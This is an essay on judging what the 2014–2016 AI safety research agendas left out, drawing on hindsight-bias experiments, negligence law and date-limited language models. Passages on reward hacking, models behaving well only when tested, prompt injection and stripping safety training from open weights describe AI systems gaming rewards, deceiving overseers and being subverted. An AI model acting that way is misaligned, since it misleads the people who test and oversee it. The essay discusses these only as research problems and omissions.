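# Judging What the AI Safety Agendas of 2014 to 2016 Left Out, Without Hindsight Bias

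## The research agendas of 2014 to 2016 and the complaint that they left things out

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm. A research agenda is a document that lists the problems a field should work on and argues for them. Four AI safety agendas appeared between December 2014 and July 2016, and they guided many later researchers. Several problems that occupy the field in 2026 are missing from these agendas or get at most a line.

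Researchers noticed the gaps fairly early. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) compared the agendas and identified problems that had received less attention than others, including systems made of many interacting agents. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that equals or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks.) *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) revised one of the 2016 lists "with the benefit of five years of hindsight". It added the detection of malicious use, the search for hazardous abilities that no designer had planned, and the possibility that a model hides what it does from the people monitoring it. Two of its four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also helped write the 2016 list.

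Neither group accused the earlier authors of carelessness. A reader comparing the old and new lists could easily do so, but whether the accusation is fair depends on what people knew at the time, what the authors openly set aside, and what sort of AI they expected.

### How the systems learn

Most modern AI uses machine learning, in which programmers set up a procedure that adjusts a system to data rather than write out the rules themselves. The system is usually a neural network, made of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and training changes the weights little by little so that the network makes fewer mistakes. Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers.

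*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates its problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices, and the same robot can illustrate the basic terms. Suppose the robot's makers collect thousands of photographs of offices, label each one "clean" or "messy", and train a network to reproduce the labels. This is supervised learning, in which someone supplies the right answers in advance.

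Suppose instead that they let the robot loose in an office, without demonstrating how to mop, and award it a point whenever its camera shows no mess. The robot tries different actions, and training makes the ones that led to points more likely. This is reinforcement learning, and the rule for awarding points is the reward function. When a neural network does the learning, the method is deep reinforcement learning. The points only approximate what the owner wants, so a robot that disables its camera scores as well as one that cleans. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high reward in a way its designer did not intend.

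Good reward functions are hard to write, so training on human feedback uses a person's judgement instead. In the version Everitt and colleagues describe, a person compares short video clips of the system's behaviour, a separate model learns to predict the person's ratings, and those predictions become the reward. If the person keeps giving low ratings to clips in which the system falls off a cliff, the system starts to lose points for falling off cliffs.

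Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained in two stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and it acquires many abilities that nobody set out to teach. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI model that could do arithmetic once it was large enough. In fine-tuning, developers train the same network on far less material, often with a reward based on human feedback, so that it answers questions helpfully and refuses dangerous requests. The network therefore already has its abilities when it learns to refuse, and anyone who holds the weights can keep training it in another direction.

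The office robot starts with almost no knowledge and learns one job, while a language model starts by learning from a large part of what people have written. In 2016, the robot was the more natural picture of where AI was heading.

### The four agendas

The earliest came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, wanted to work out the theory that people would need before they could trust a machine smarter than themselves. They posed six topics:

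- realistic world-models, or how a system should reason about a world that contains the system itself;
- decision theory, or what makes an action the best one available;
- logical uncertainty, or how to reason without being able to work out every consequence of what one knows;
- Vingean reflection, or how a system can reason reliably about a successor more intelligent than it is;
- corrigibility, or how to build a system that does not resist correction or shutdown;
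- value learning, or how a system could learn what to value.

MIRI released the agenda in December 2014 as *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, along with a post called *Our new technical research agenda overview*. MIRI renamed the agenda in July 2016 to distinguish it from a newer one.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) is the broadest of these agendas. It drew on a 2015 conference about the future of AI and was the basis of an open letter that collected over 8,000 signatures. Its short-term priorities cover unemployment, legal liability, autonomous weapons and four branches of computer science: verification (proving that a system meets its specification), validity (making sure that a system which meets its specification does nothing unwanted), security (keeping out intruders) and control (keeping people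 able to intervene). Its long-term priorities cover what the same four branches would require once machines outperform people at most mental tasks. It too uses the example of a cleaning machine, a robot vacuum that is tasked with picking up as much dirt as possible and so empties its container on the floor to collect the same dirt again.

Amodei and five co-authors, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, published *Concrete Problems* in June 2016. They confined themselves to accidents, which they defined as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design", and looked for problems ready for experiments on the machine learning of the day. There are five, and the robot can fail at each:

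- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because the shortest path to the mess goes through it.
- Reward hacking: it covers a mess with something it cannot see through and collects the reward for a clean room.
- Scalable oversight: it should throw away stray sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but nobody has time to check every decision.
- Safe exploration: it tries out mopping strategies, and one of them puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
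- Distributional shift: it learned its habits in an office, and on a factory floor some of them are dangerous.

Amodei and colleagues sorted these problems by cause. Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective. Oversight is difficult even with the right objective if checking the system's behavior against it takes too much time or money. The other two problems arise from the learning process, when the system explores or when it meets conditions its training did not cover.

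MIRI also published the last of the four, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, in July 2016. In it, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues asked how to keep increasingly capable systems descended from the machine learning of the time in line with their operators' interests. Three of their eight topics involve humans closely: systems that detect when their training leaves a question open, systems that imitate people, and systems that help an overseer assess their actions. The other five concern systems that act more freely. These should have goals about the world rather than their own sensor readings, concepts that exclude odd borderline cases, a measure of their impact, a disposition to stop once a task is done well enough, and no built-in incentive to deceive their operators or compete with them for resources.

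The lists overlap a good deal. *New paper*, MIRI's post announcing its second agenda, matches informed oversight with scalable oversight, and impact measures with avoiding side effects. The authors also knew one another's work. Taylor and colleagues say that conversations with Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, inspired some of their topics, and Russell and colleagues cite the 2014 agenda. A problem's absence from all four lists is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if four independent groups had overlooked it.

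### Six omissions as test cases

An omission is a problem that people now think is important but that an agenda does not propose to research, even if the agenda mentions it. Six such omissions can serve as test cases for a method of judgement.

- Deliberate misuse: a person uses an AI system to do harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, write that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not exclude meaningful help to novices who want to make biological weapons.
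- Faked good behaviour: a model behaves well while people train or test it and differently at other times, rather as Volkswagen built cars to get past emissions monitors (the comparison comes from Hendrycks and colleagues). Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes a good test result less reassuring.
- Measurement of dangerous capabilities: developers or outsiders find out what harm a model could do or help with, ideally before its release. By late 2025 at least 12 companies had safety frameworks describing the tests and precautions they intended to use, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and a framework of that kind is only as good as its tests.
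- Removable safety training: somebody who has a model's weights trains its refusals away. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, the same update put the best of these less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and developers cannot recall them.
- Hostile instructions hidden in text an AI reads: an attacker plants commands in a web page or an email, and a model that reads the text on a user's behalf follows them. The usual name is prompt injection. Such attacks succeeded less often as 2025 went on, but skilled attackers with ten attempts could still get past models' safeguards about half the time.
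- AI agents acting together: several systems that act on their own cooperate, compete or pass errors to one another. Developers now divide large jobs among many agents, and a test of one agent says little about what a group of them will do.

Some of these fit the word "omission" better than others, and the answer depends on which document is being judged. *Concrete Problems* contains only one question about abuse, in a list of related topics near the end, and proposes no research on it, which counts as an omission. Russell and colleagues, however, do raise misuse when they ask whether autonomous weapons would become a favourite tool of terrorists. Soares and Fallenstein write repeatedly about a machine's incentives to deceive its programmers, but it is debatable whether that covers faked good behaviour as people meet it in 2026.

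### Three kinds of omission

A stated exclusion is an omission that the authors named and set aside, with or without a reason.

An omission from an agenda counts as a foreseeable blind spot only if somebody had already described the problem in print, the authors had not deliberately left it out, and it would have mattered in the kind of AI they expected.

A paradigm is the dominant way of building AI at a given time, such as deep reinforcement learning or large language models. A paradigm-caused gap is an omission that matters mainly because developers adopted a paradigm that few people expected when the authors wrote.

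An invented example shows the difference. In 1905, a committee of engineers publishes a list of research problems for safe passenger flight. Like most of their colleagues, the members expect people to fly in hydrogen airships. In the introduction, they leave sabotage to the police, which makes it a stated exclusion. They don't mention static sparks, although an engineering journal described a hydrogen fire from that cause the year before, so sparks are a foreseeable blind spot. They also don't mention runway length. This is a paradigm-caused gap, because airships need no runway and nobody notices the omission until aeroplanes have taken over.

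One omission can fit more than one of these descriptions. Suppose the committee also ignored engine failure, which the journals had covered. An airship whose engine stops will drift, which is serious enough to belong on the list, so engine failure is a foreseeable blind spot. It is also a paradigm-caused gap, because most of its later importance came from aeroplanes, which come down when their engines stop. If the committee had written that it would not deal with winged machines, runways would be both a stated exclusion and a paradigm-caused gap. Within one document, an omission cannot, by definition, be both a stated exclusion and a foreseeable blind spot. It can be both across four documents, since a problem explicitly excluded from one may go unmentioned in another.

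Some omissions fit none of the three. If the airship's frame weakened through a kind of metal fatigue that nobody had yet described, the problem would have mattered in the machine the committee expected, but the committee could not have read about it.

### Judging the authors and learning from the gaps

People go back to old agendas either to decide whether the authors judged badly or to learn what to do now. These two purposes need different standards of evidence.

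We should judge the authors only by what they knew or could reasonably have found out. The fact that a problem later became serious does not show that it was careless to leave it out. Each problem added to an agenda also takes time and money from the others, and an agenda that includes everything gives no guidance. Somebody who criticises the airship committee for leaving out runways has to show that a well-informed engineer in 1905 would have included them, and would have been right to give them the space.

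When the aim is to learn rather than to judge, we can use everything that has happened since, and fault doesn't matter. The missing runways are nobody's fault, but they suggest making a habit of going through a finished list and asking what would change if a rival machine won. In the sabotage case, the committee was entitled to leave the problem to the police, and the useful question is whether the police ever took it up.

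The second purpose is practical, because researchers are still writing agendas. Singapore convened an international meeting on AI safety research in May 2026, which produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

Readers can go wrong by using one standard where the other belongs. Someone who has learned from the outcome that misuse matters may come to feel that it was always obvious, and blame the authors for that reason. The opposite mistake is to conclude, correctly, that the authors were not to blame, but never ask whether an easy check would have caught the problem anyway.

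## Experiments on how knowing the outcome distorts judgement

People tend to see an event as more predictable after it has happened than before. Psychologists call this hindsight bias and measure it in two ways. In the memory design, people estimate how likely something is, find out what happened, and then try to recall their estimate. The bias is how far the recalled estimate has moved towards the outcome. In the hypothetical design, some people judge an event without knowing the outcome (the foresight condition), while others know it and try to answer as if they did not. The bias is the difference between the two groups' answers.

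A critic who reads a 2016 agenda in 2026 is in the same position as the experimental participants who know the outcome. Someone who helped write that agenda and now tries to remember what seemed important in 2016 is doing what participants do in the memory task, but usually without a written estimate to check against.

### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff introduced the hypothetical design in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975). Students in Israel read about 150 words about an event they were unlikely to know of. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. According to the passage, there were only about 12,000 Gurkhas, but they were brave and the mountains suited their raids. The British commanders were used to fighting on the plains, their troops suffered from heat and cold, and their officers "learned caution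 only after sharp reverses".

Fischhoff divided the students at random into five groups. One group read only the passage. Each of the other four read an extra sentence that presented one of four possible endings as the true one, so three of these groups received false information. Everyone then gave a probability to each ending "in the light of the information appearing in the passage". These are the averages for 100 English-speaking students, twenty to a group:

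| Ending | Students who knew no ending | Students who believed this ending had occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (what really happened) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using this war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. That made 24 comparisons like the four in the table. In every one, people gave an ending a higher probability when told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The odds they gave a British victory rose from about 0.5 to 1 to about 1.3 to 1. Across all the endings the odds roughly doubled, and they grew by a larger factor when the ending had seemed unlikely. This difference is partly arithmetic, since adding ten points to a low probability multiplies the odds by more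 than adding ten points to an even chance. It is still a reason to be careful when judging the agendas, because few people in 2016 expected language models to dominate the field.

The students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much each statement in the passage mattered. Hebrew-speaking students who knew no ending gave the statement that the officers had learned caution late an average of 4.28. The average was 5.78 among those who believed the British had won and 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. Similarly, a reader of old AI papers who knows what came later may take the single question about abuse in *Concrete Problems* for a warning that the authors failed to heed, when in 2016 it was one question among many.

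In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students who had read an ending to answer as they would have done without it. They still rated that ending 9.2 points more likely than people who had really not known it. In a third experiment, the closest of them to judging an agenda, Fischhoff asked 94 students to guess how students at other universities, who did not know the ending, had answered. Students who had read an ending credited the others with 8.7 points more foresight than did students who had not.

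Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth used the memory design on President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Before the trips, students estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Chairman Mao. Later they tried to remember their estimates. According to the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, 84 percent of those who waited three to six months remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. The bias was weaker among those who waited only two weeks. Many events that the students had rated as nearly impossible took place, but almost none of what happened would have been surprising given the forecasts they remembered.

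A higher estimate after the event is sometimes correct. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn that holds an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. Someone draws four balls, putting each one back, and gets two of each colour, so the estimated chance that the next is blue is 50 percent. The next ball is blue, so the estimate should rise (to 4/7, or about 57 percent, if every mixture was equally likely to begin with). In the same way, a reader in 2026 has seen ten more years of AI and can reasonably conclude that misuse was always more likely than people thought. But the reader would be wrong to assume that people writing in 2016 had that evidence too.

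*On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises* (Slovic and Fischhoff, 1977) applied the method to scientific results. Participants read about studies with two possible results. In one, researchers treated a hurricane with a chemical, and the hurricane could grow stronger or weaker. In another, described in *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (Groß and Bayen, 2021), researchers injected a female rat with blood from a mother rat to see whether it would show maternal behaviour. People who had read a result thought it more probable than people who had not, and more likely to recur if the study were repeated. This matters here because much of the case against the old agendas rests on research findings. Anyone who has read that a little further training can strip a model of its refusals will find it hard to think as if that were still an open question.

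### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

By 2012 more than 800 papers had dealt with hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, reviewed them and divided the bias into three components:

- memory distortion ("I said it would happen"), in which people misremember their own earlier judgement;
- inevitability ("It had to happen"), in which they come to think that events could hardly have gone another way;
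- foreseeability ("I knew it would happen"), in which they believe that they themselves could have predicted the outcome.

The three forms of hindsight bias have different causes. Memory distortion comes from forgetting and from new knowledge mixing with old. The sense that an outcome was inevitable depends on having a good causal story for it. The sense that it was foreseeable depends more on feelings, including how easily an explanation comes to mind and how much a person wants to look competent.

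Inevitability is the main danger for a critic, because the story since 2016 is easy to tell. Developers trained larger networks on more text, the networks became useful, millions of people started using them, and some of those people had bad intentions. Each step seems to lead to the next, and Roese and Vohs report that the bias is greater when the story is better. Foreseeability is a more personal error, in which a critic who was already working in the field decides that any competent person would have seen the problem. Memory distortion affects critics who recall having warned everyone. It is the easiest of the three to check, because readers can look for the warning in dated documents.

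An author can also make the opposite error and underestimate how foreseeable a failure was, because believing "I never could have seen it coming" protects self-esteem. Several studies have found less hindsight bias, or even the reverse of it, among people who may bear some responsibility for the outcome. Groß and Bayen mention a study in which manufacturing workers who had lost their jobs showed less hindsight bias about the layoffs than colleagues who had kept theirs.

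Yet some disappointed people show more of the bias, as Benjamin Netanyahu's supporters did after the 1999 Israeli election. Kara-Yakoubian and Spaniol (2024) asked 272 adults to predict the electoral votes in the 2020 US presidential election and, about three weeks later, to recall their predictions. Republicans showed more hindsight bias about Joe Biden's win than Democrats did (PsyPost, *Republicans showed more hindsight bias than Democrats for Biden’s win*). Roese and Vohs suggest that control explains the difference. In their view, people who could have changed the result prefer to think it was unforeseeable, while bystanders like to think they knew. If they are right, an agenda's author and its critic are likely to err in opposite directions, and averaging their recollections is no substitute for documents from the time.

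Groß and Bayen's own experiment shows that the components of hindsight bias can move in opposite directions, so the same person can find an ending surprising and still misremember having half expected it. In the experiment, 46 younger and 45 older adults listened to recordings of 16 everyday situations, imagined themselves in each one, and rated how foreseeable and how inevitable its ending was. They then heard the endings and rated the situations again. On a 100-point scale, foreseeability ratings fell by 12.6 points and inevitability ratings by 8.5, and both fell more after bad endings than good ones. Over the same quarter of an hour, participants' memories of what they had expected moved 7.2 points towards what happened.

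Groß and Bayen suggest that the endings came to seem less inevitable because listeners were given no reasons for them, and it is hard to feel that something had to happen without knowing why. Critics of the agendas, by contrast, can find many explanations in the research literature since 2016.

### How large the bias is

Replications have given mixed results. The usual measure is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in which Fischhoff told people to ignore the ending. According to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, they tested 890 people in 2021 and found an average d of 0.60, which is larger than many effects in psychology. They also repeated Slovic and Fischhoff's work on research results with 608 people, for which FORRT's *On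 the psychology of experimental surprises* gives a d of 0.40.

Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same Fischhoff experiment with 431 Brazilians, after registering their plan in advance. They found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not. When they pooled all their comparisons, d was only 0.12. FORRT lists another failed replication, by Pinto in 2024.

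Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, fall between these extremes. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) covered 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a d of about 0.35. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) covered 95 studies and found a d of 0.39. With an effect of that size, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than roughly 65 percent of those who do not, compared with 50 percent if there were no bias. Expertise may not reduce the bias. Roese and Vohs note that the older meta-analysis linked expertise to a smaller bias, but the newer one, which defined experts more strictly, found no relation.

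Hindsight bias is real and moderate in size on average, but it does not appear reliably in any particular case, so taking ten points off every judgement would not correct for it. Accusing a critic of the bias does not refute the criticism either. The critic may have good evidence that the authors should have known, and the experiments are a reason to ask for it.

### Accounts written afterwards

Most people who judge an old agenda have also read later accounts of it, which can pass on hindsight bias. Wikipedia is useful for studying this because it keeps every earlier version of an article. Researchers who compared versions from before and after various events found no trace of the bias in most articles, but they did find it in articles about disasters.

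*I knew it all along* (von der Beck, 2018) discusses a good example, the article on the Fukushima nuclear plant. Eight weeks after the 2011 accident, the article strongly suggested that a disaster had been coming. Much of the added material, such as the known risks of that type of reactor, was true and had been available before the accident, but the editors had not thought it worth including then. A history of AI safety can mislead in the same way without any false sentences if it quotes three papers from 2015 that mention a problem and leaves out the hundreds that do not.

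Von der Beck then had 176 people write encyclopedia articles about an imaginary Spanish dam, using the same eleven newspaper items. Some of the writers also learned that the dam had collapsed. Raters who did not know which writers had learned this scored each article from 1 to 5 on how strongly it pointed to a disaster. Articles by writers who knew of the collapse averaged 2.49, against 1.92 for the rest, although everyone had instructions to follow Wikipedia's neutrality rules. Writing in groups made no difference.

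Readers pick up the bias from what they read. In one study, 446 people across six countries read either the old or the new version of the Fukushima article. Nearly all of them probably already knew about the accident. Those who read the new version rated the accident 1.2 points more likely on an 11-point scale, but they did not rate it more inevitable. In a smaller follow-up, the new version raised likelihood ratings among Americans but not among Vietnamese readers.

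Hindsight bias can occur even when nobody knows the true outcome. Days after Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 vanished in March 2014, von der Beck asked people what had probably happened to it. A year later the aircraft was still missing, but opinion had moved from hijacking to technical failure. People who tried to recall their original answers said they had given technical failure a 41 percent chance, when they had given it 21 percent. Several of the dangers that critics now find missing from the agendas are also partly conjecture, such as how often models fake good behaviour outside experiments. A widely shared guess about these dangers may distort memories of 2016 as much as an established fact would.

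### Judging a precaution, and judging a decision

A critic of an agenda usually wants to know whether its authors should have acted differently, which is a further step from asking how likely something was. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested that step with the case of a city that owned a drawbridge. The city could pay an operator to watch the bridge through the winter, in case debris caught on it and caused a flood. Participants were to consider the precaution justified if the chance of a flood was above 10 percent. Among those who decided in advance, 24 percent thought that the city should pay. Others read the same facts plus the news that a flood had occurred, and 57 percent of them found the city negligent for not paying. A further group received an explicit warning about hindsight, and 56 percent of that group still found the city negligent. (How courts try to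 deal with this belongs to the law of foreseeability.)

Even a critic who knew exactly what people believed in 2016 could show outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when it was made. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, told participants about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition whose doctor chose an operation that kills 8 percent of patients. Participants thought better of the doctor's decision if they read that the man had survived than if they read that he had died. Hindsight bias cannot easily explain this difference, because all the participants were told the risk was 8 percent.

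Outcome bias also affects which omissions critics discuss. The agendas left out many problems, most of which never became important, and nobody blames the authors for omitting those. The six omissions used as test cases here were chosen because they turned out to matter. To judge the authors' selection fairly, a critic would also have to count the problems they were right to leave out.

### What reduces the bias

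*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's review of the subject, reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect. It suggests that helping people reconstruct past perspectives might reduce the bias.

The remedy with the best record is to explain how things could have turned out otherwise. Arkes and colleagues (1988) gave clinicians a patient's symptoms and several possible diagnoses, then told them which diagnosis was correct. Some also had to write down a reason why each diagnosis might have been true. According to Roese and Vohs, these clinicians showed less hindsight bias than the others, but still showed some.

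In several experiments, people who had to produce ten explanations of how something else could have happened ended up more biased than people who had to produce two. Most people find two easy and ten hard, and they tend to mistake the difficulty for evidence that nothing else could have happened. The effect disappeared when the experimenters led participants to blame the difficulty on something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend producing two or three alternatives at most.

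Imagining a different result helps, but imagining a cause that explains the real result too neatly can make hindsight bias worse. Thinking "She could have won" makes a tennis player's defeat seem less certain, but thinking "She would have won if she had trained harder" explains the defeat and so makes it seem bound to happen. Suppose a critic writes that an agenda would have covered hostile instructions hidden in text if one of its authors had come from computer security. That may be true, but having a satisfying reason for the gap may make the critic surer that it was avoidable. Describing two believable versions of 2026 in which hostile instructions are a minor nuisance would be safer.

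Another idea is to form an opinion of the agenda before reading about what came later. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, tested whether the order of judgements matters, using Slovic and Fischhoff's scenarios with 90 people from psychology courses. Each person judged one scenario first without the result and then with it, and another scenario in the opposite order. Two weeks later, 64 of them judged both scenarios again and were told to answer as if they did not know the result. The table shows the average probability they gave to the result that had supposedly occurred.

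| Order of the first two judgements | First | Second | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the result, then with it | 49.8% | 62.8% | 63.2% |
| With the result, then without it | 58.9% | 49.2% | 54.2% |

People who had just made an unbiased estimate still raised it by 13 points on reading the result, and were still at the higher figure two weeks later. People did better if they made their last judgement without the result on the page. Salmen and colleagues argue that part of the bias comes from the conventions of conversation. When an experimenter displays a result prominently, people assume they are supposed to use it, and when the experimenter removes it, they assume they should not. They then remember the last answer they gave. Confidence was not a sign of accuracy, because people who claimed to remember their earlier answers exactly gave the highest probabilities.

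A critic could copy the successful order by reading the later history first, setting it aside, and finally writing a judgement based only on documents from 2016. This may help only a little, because the students had known a single made-up result for a few minutes, while anyone in AI safety has known the real one for years.

### Language models that stop at a date

These remedies all leave the judgement to a person who knows the outcome. A language model trained only on text from before the outcome could provide a foresight condition for a year from which no uninformed people remain.

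Suppose a developer trained one model on text up to June 2016 and an otherwise identical model on text up to 2026. Researchers could give each model the introduction to *Concrete Problems*, ask it several hundred times to propose research problems, and count how often its answers mentioned misuse or safety training that can be removed. If both models often proposed misuse, the paper's omission of it would look easier to avoid. If only the later model did, a critic who finds the problem obvious is probably drawing on later events.

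Models of this sort exist. *Time Machine GPT* (Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues, 2024) describes a series of small models, each trained on text from before a different year. In 2025, Göttlich, Loibner and colleagues announced Ranke-4B, a family of models for historians, with training cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. A small model may miss a problem because it lacks ability, and the omission would then be no evidence of whether the problem could have been foreseen in 2016.

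An up-to-date model may use its knowledge of later events even when told to pretend that the year is 2016, so this cheaper method is unsafe. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) asked a model to predict the risks facing companies from transcripts of calls with investors in late 2019. Its predictions mentioned the COVID-19 pandemic, which nobody on those calls could have foreseen. Sarkar and Vafa also found problems with using instructions to prevent this. Similarly, a warning did not help Kamin and Rachlinski's participants.

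Later information can get into even a properly date-limited model. A web page from 2014 may contain a paragraph added in 2019. A blog post that had twenty readers in 2015 and later became famous will appear many times in a modern collection of old text, so the model learns to treat it as common knowledge. Fine-tuning is especially risky here because developers usually use recent examples. Training the model to refuse requests for help with weapons, for instance, also teaches it that misuse is a problem. Researchers can look for leaks by asking the model about things nobody could have known at the cutoff, such as the title of a 2017 paper. A correct answer would show that later information had leaked in, but a wrong one would not rule it out.

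Even a clean model would be trained only on published text. The agendas could also draw on conversations, unpublished drafts and a sense of what colleagues would take seriously, and some of that may have given reasons to leave out problems that look important in the published record.

### Naming a problem and thinking of it

In nearly all the experiments with people, participants judged an event that somebody else had already named. Fischhoff's students, for example, were given four possible endings, including a stalemate with a peace settlement. People writing a research agenda have to think of the problems themselves, and they can leave out one that they would have rated as serious if anyone had mentioned it.

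*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) is closer to this report's question, because it tested whether people notice what a list leaves out. Participants saw a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start, with branches for causes such as the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, and a last branch for all other problems. They attributed about 8 percent of failures to that last branch. Other participants saw the same diagram without three of its main branches: the starting system, the ignition, and mischief or vandalism. Their estimate for "all other problems" should have risen to about 47 percent to cover the missing causes, but it rose only to 14 percent. Experienced mechanics also underestimated what was missing.

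If the agendas' authors were like these participants, a tidy list of five or eight problems would have made it harder for them and their reviewers to notice a sixth or a ninth. The finding also means that a foresight condition for 2016 could make the people in it seem more foresighted than they were. If a survey that year had asked AI researchers how likely criminals were to misuse AI, they might have given high estimates, and many of them could still have written an agenda without mentioning it.

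## What counts as foreseeable in law, patents and the history of science

Courts often have to decide whether somebody should have thought of a danger that nobody had mentioned to them. Patent officials face a similar question about inventions, which tend to look obvious once someone has made them. Legal rules specify what an accuser has to show, and several of them can be used to judge research agendas, though they do not remove hindsight bias.

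### Negligence and the knowledge of the time

In law, a person is negligent if they take less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. Courts compare a professional with competent members of the same profession, and consider only what such people knew at the time.

On 13 October 1947, two men were paralysed from the waist down after minor operations at a hospital in Chesterfield, England. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the England and Wales Court of Appeal attributed the paralysis to disinfectant that had seeped into their spinal anaesthetic through cracks in the glass ampoules too fine to see. The hospital kept the ampoules in disinfectant so that germs on the glass would not get onto the needle. The anaesthetist had checked each ampoule for cracks but did not know that there could be invisible ones. British anaesthetists first learned of the risk from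 a book published in 1951. Lord Justice Denning said that the court "must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles," and the judges rejected the men's claim because they accepted that a competent anaesthetist in 1947 would not have known of the risk.

The hospital could easily have made the contamination visible by dyeing the disinfectant a deep colour. Some other hospitals did this, and American publications had mentioned colouring. Another of the judges, Lord Justice Somervell, remarked that the anaesthetist would only have had to speak a sentence to a nurse. But the anaesthetist had never heard of the method and had no reason to think it was needed. Critics of an agenda sometimes point out that it could easily have included one more line. By the reasoning in *Roe*, that matters only if its authors had some reason to suspect the problem.

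### The Hand formula

When people do know of a risk, a court has to decide how much they should have done about it. The best-known rule comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), decided by the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. In January 1944, the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, drifted against a tanker whose propeller made a hole in her, and sank. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking because her attendant had gone ashore the day before. Her owner sought compensation from the companies whose workers had mishandled the ropes, and the judges had to decide whether the owner was partly to blame for leaving the barge unattended.

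Judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge's owner is at fault for not taking a precaution if the burden of taking it (B) is less than the probability that the barge will break away (P) multiplied by the loss if it does (L), or B < P × L. Although an attendant has to go ashore sometimes, the court held that someone should have been aboard during working hours because tugs were constantly moving barges around the crowded wartime harbour. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. A modern summary of American law, quoted in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, lists the same three factors but specifies the *foreseeable* likelihood and severity of the harm.

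To apply the formula to an agenda, suppose that in 2016 some authors have a list of five problems and are considering a sixth. They expect that adding it would take ten years of researchers' time away from the other five, and that this time would otherwise have prevented 10 units of harm, so the burden, B, is 10. They think the sixth problem has a 5 percent chance of becoming serious and would then cause 1,000 units of harm. P × L is therefore 50, which is more than B, so it seems that they should add the problem.

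However, ten years of research would not prevent all of that harm. If it prevented a tenth, the expected benefit would be 0.05 × 1,000 × 0.1, or 5 units. That is less than the burden, so leaving the problem out is the right decision.

Ten years later the problem has become serious, and a critic tries to estimate how probable it looked in 2016. The break-even point in this example is 10 percent, the same threshold that Kamin and Rachlinski set in their drawbridge experiment. If the critic says 15 percent instead of 5, the expected benefit is 15 units and the authors appear to have been negligent. A fairly small bias is enough to cross the threshold, and Fischhoff's students raised their estimates by about ten percentage points when they learned an outcome.

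The burden also depends on how serious the listed problems are. Some of the agendas' authors worried about machines that would outperform people at nearly everything, and they may have thought that taking time from the listed problems would be extremely harmful. To judge whether an omitted problem belonged on the list, the critic has to compare it with the weakest problem that was included, because showing that it could do enormous damage is not enough.

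### When an invention is obvious

An inventor cannot patent something that would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. *Nonobviousness* (Karshtedt, 2021) explains that officials and judges in the United States now apply this test as of the date of the patent application, even if a court hears the dispute many years later.

In *Graham v. John Deere Co. of Kansas City* (1966), the US Supreme Court set out how courts should judge whether an invention was obvious. A court first establishes the prior art, meaning what people in the field had already made or published. It then compares the prior art with the invention, determines how skilled an ordinary practitioner was, and decides whether the difference would have been obvious to such a person. Judges may also consider outside evidence. For example, if an industry had needed a product for years and other companies had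 tried and failed to make it, the solution was probably not obvious. The Court thought such evidence could help judges resist hindsight.

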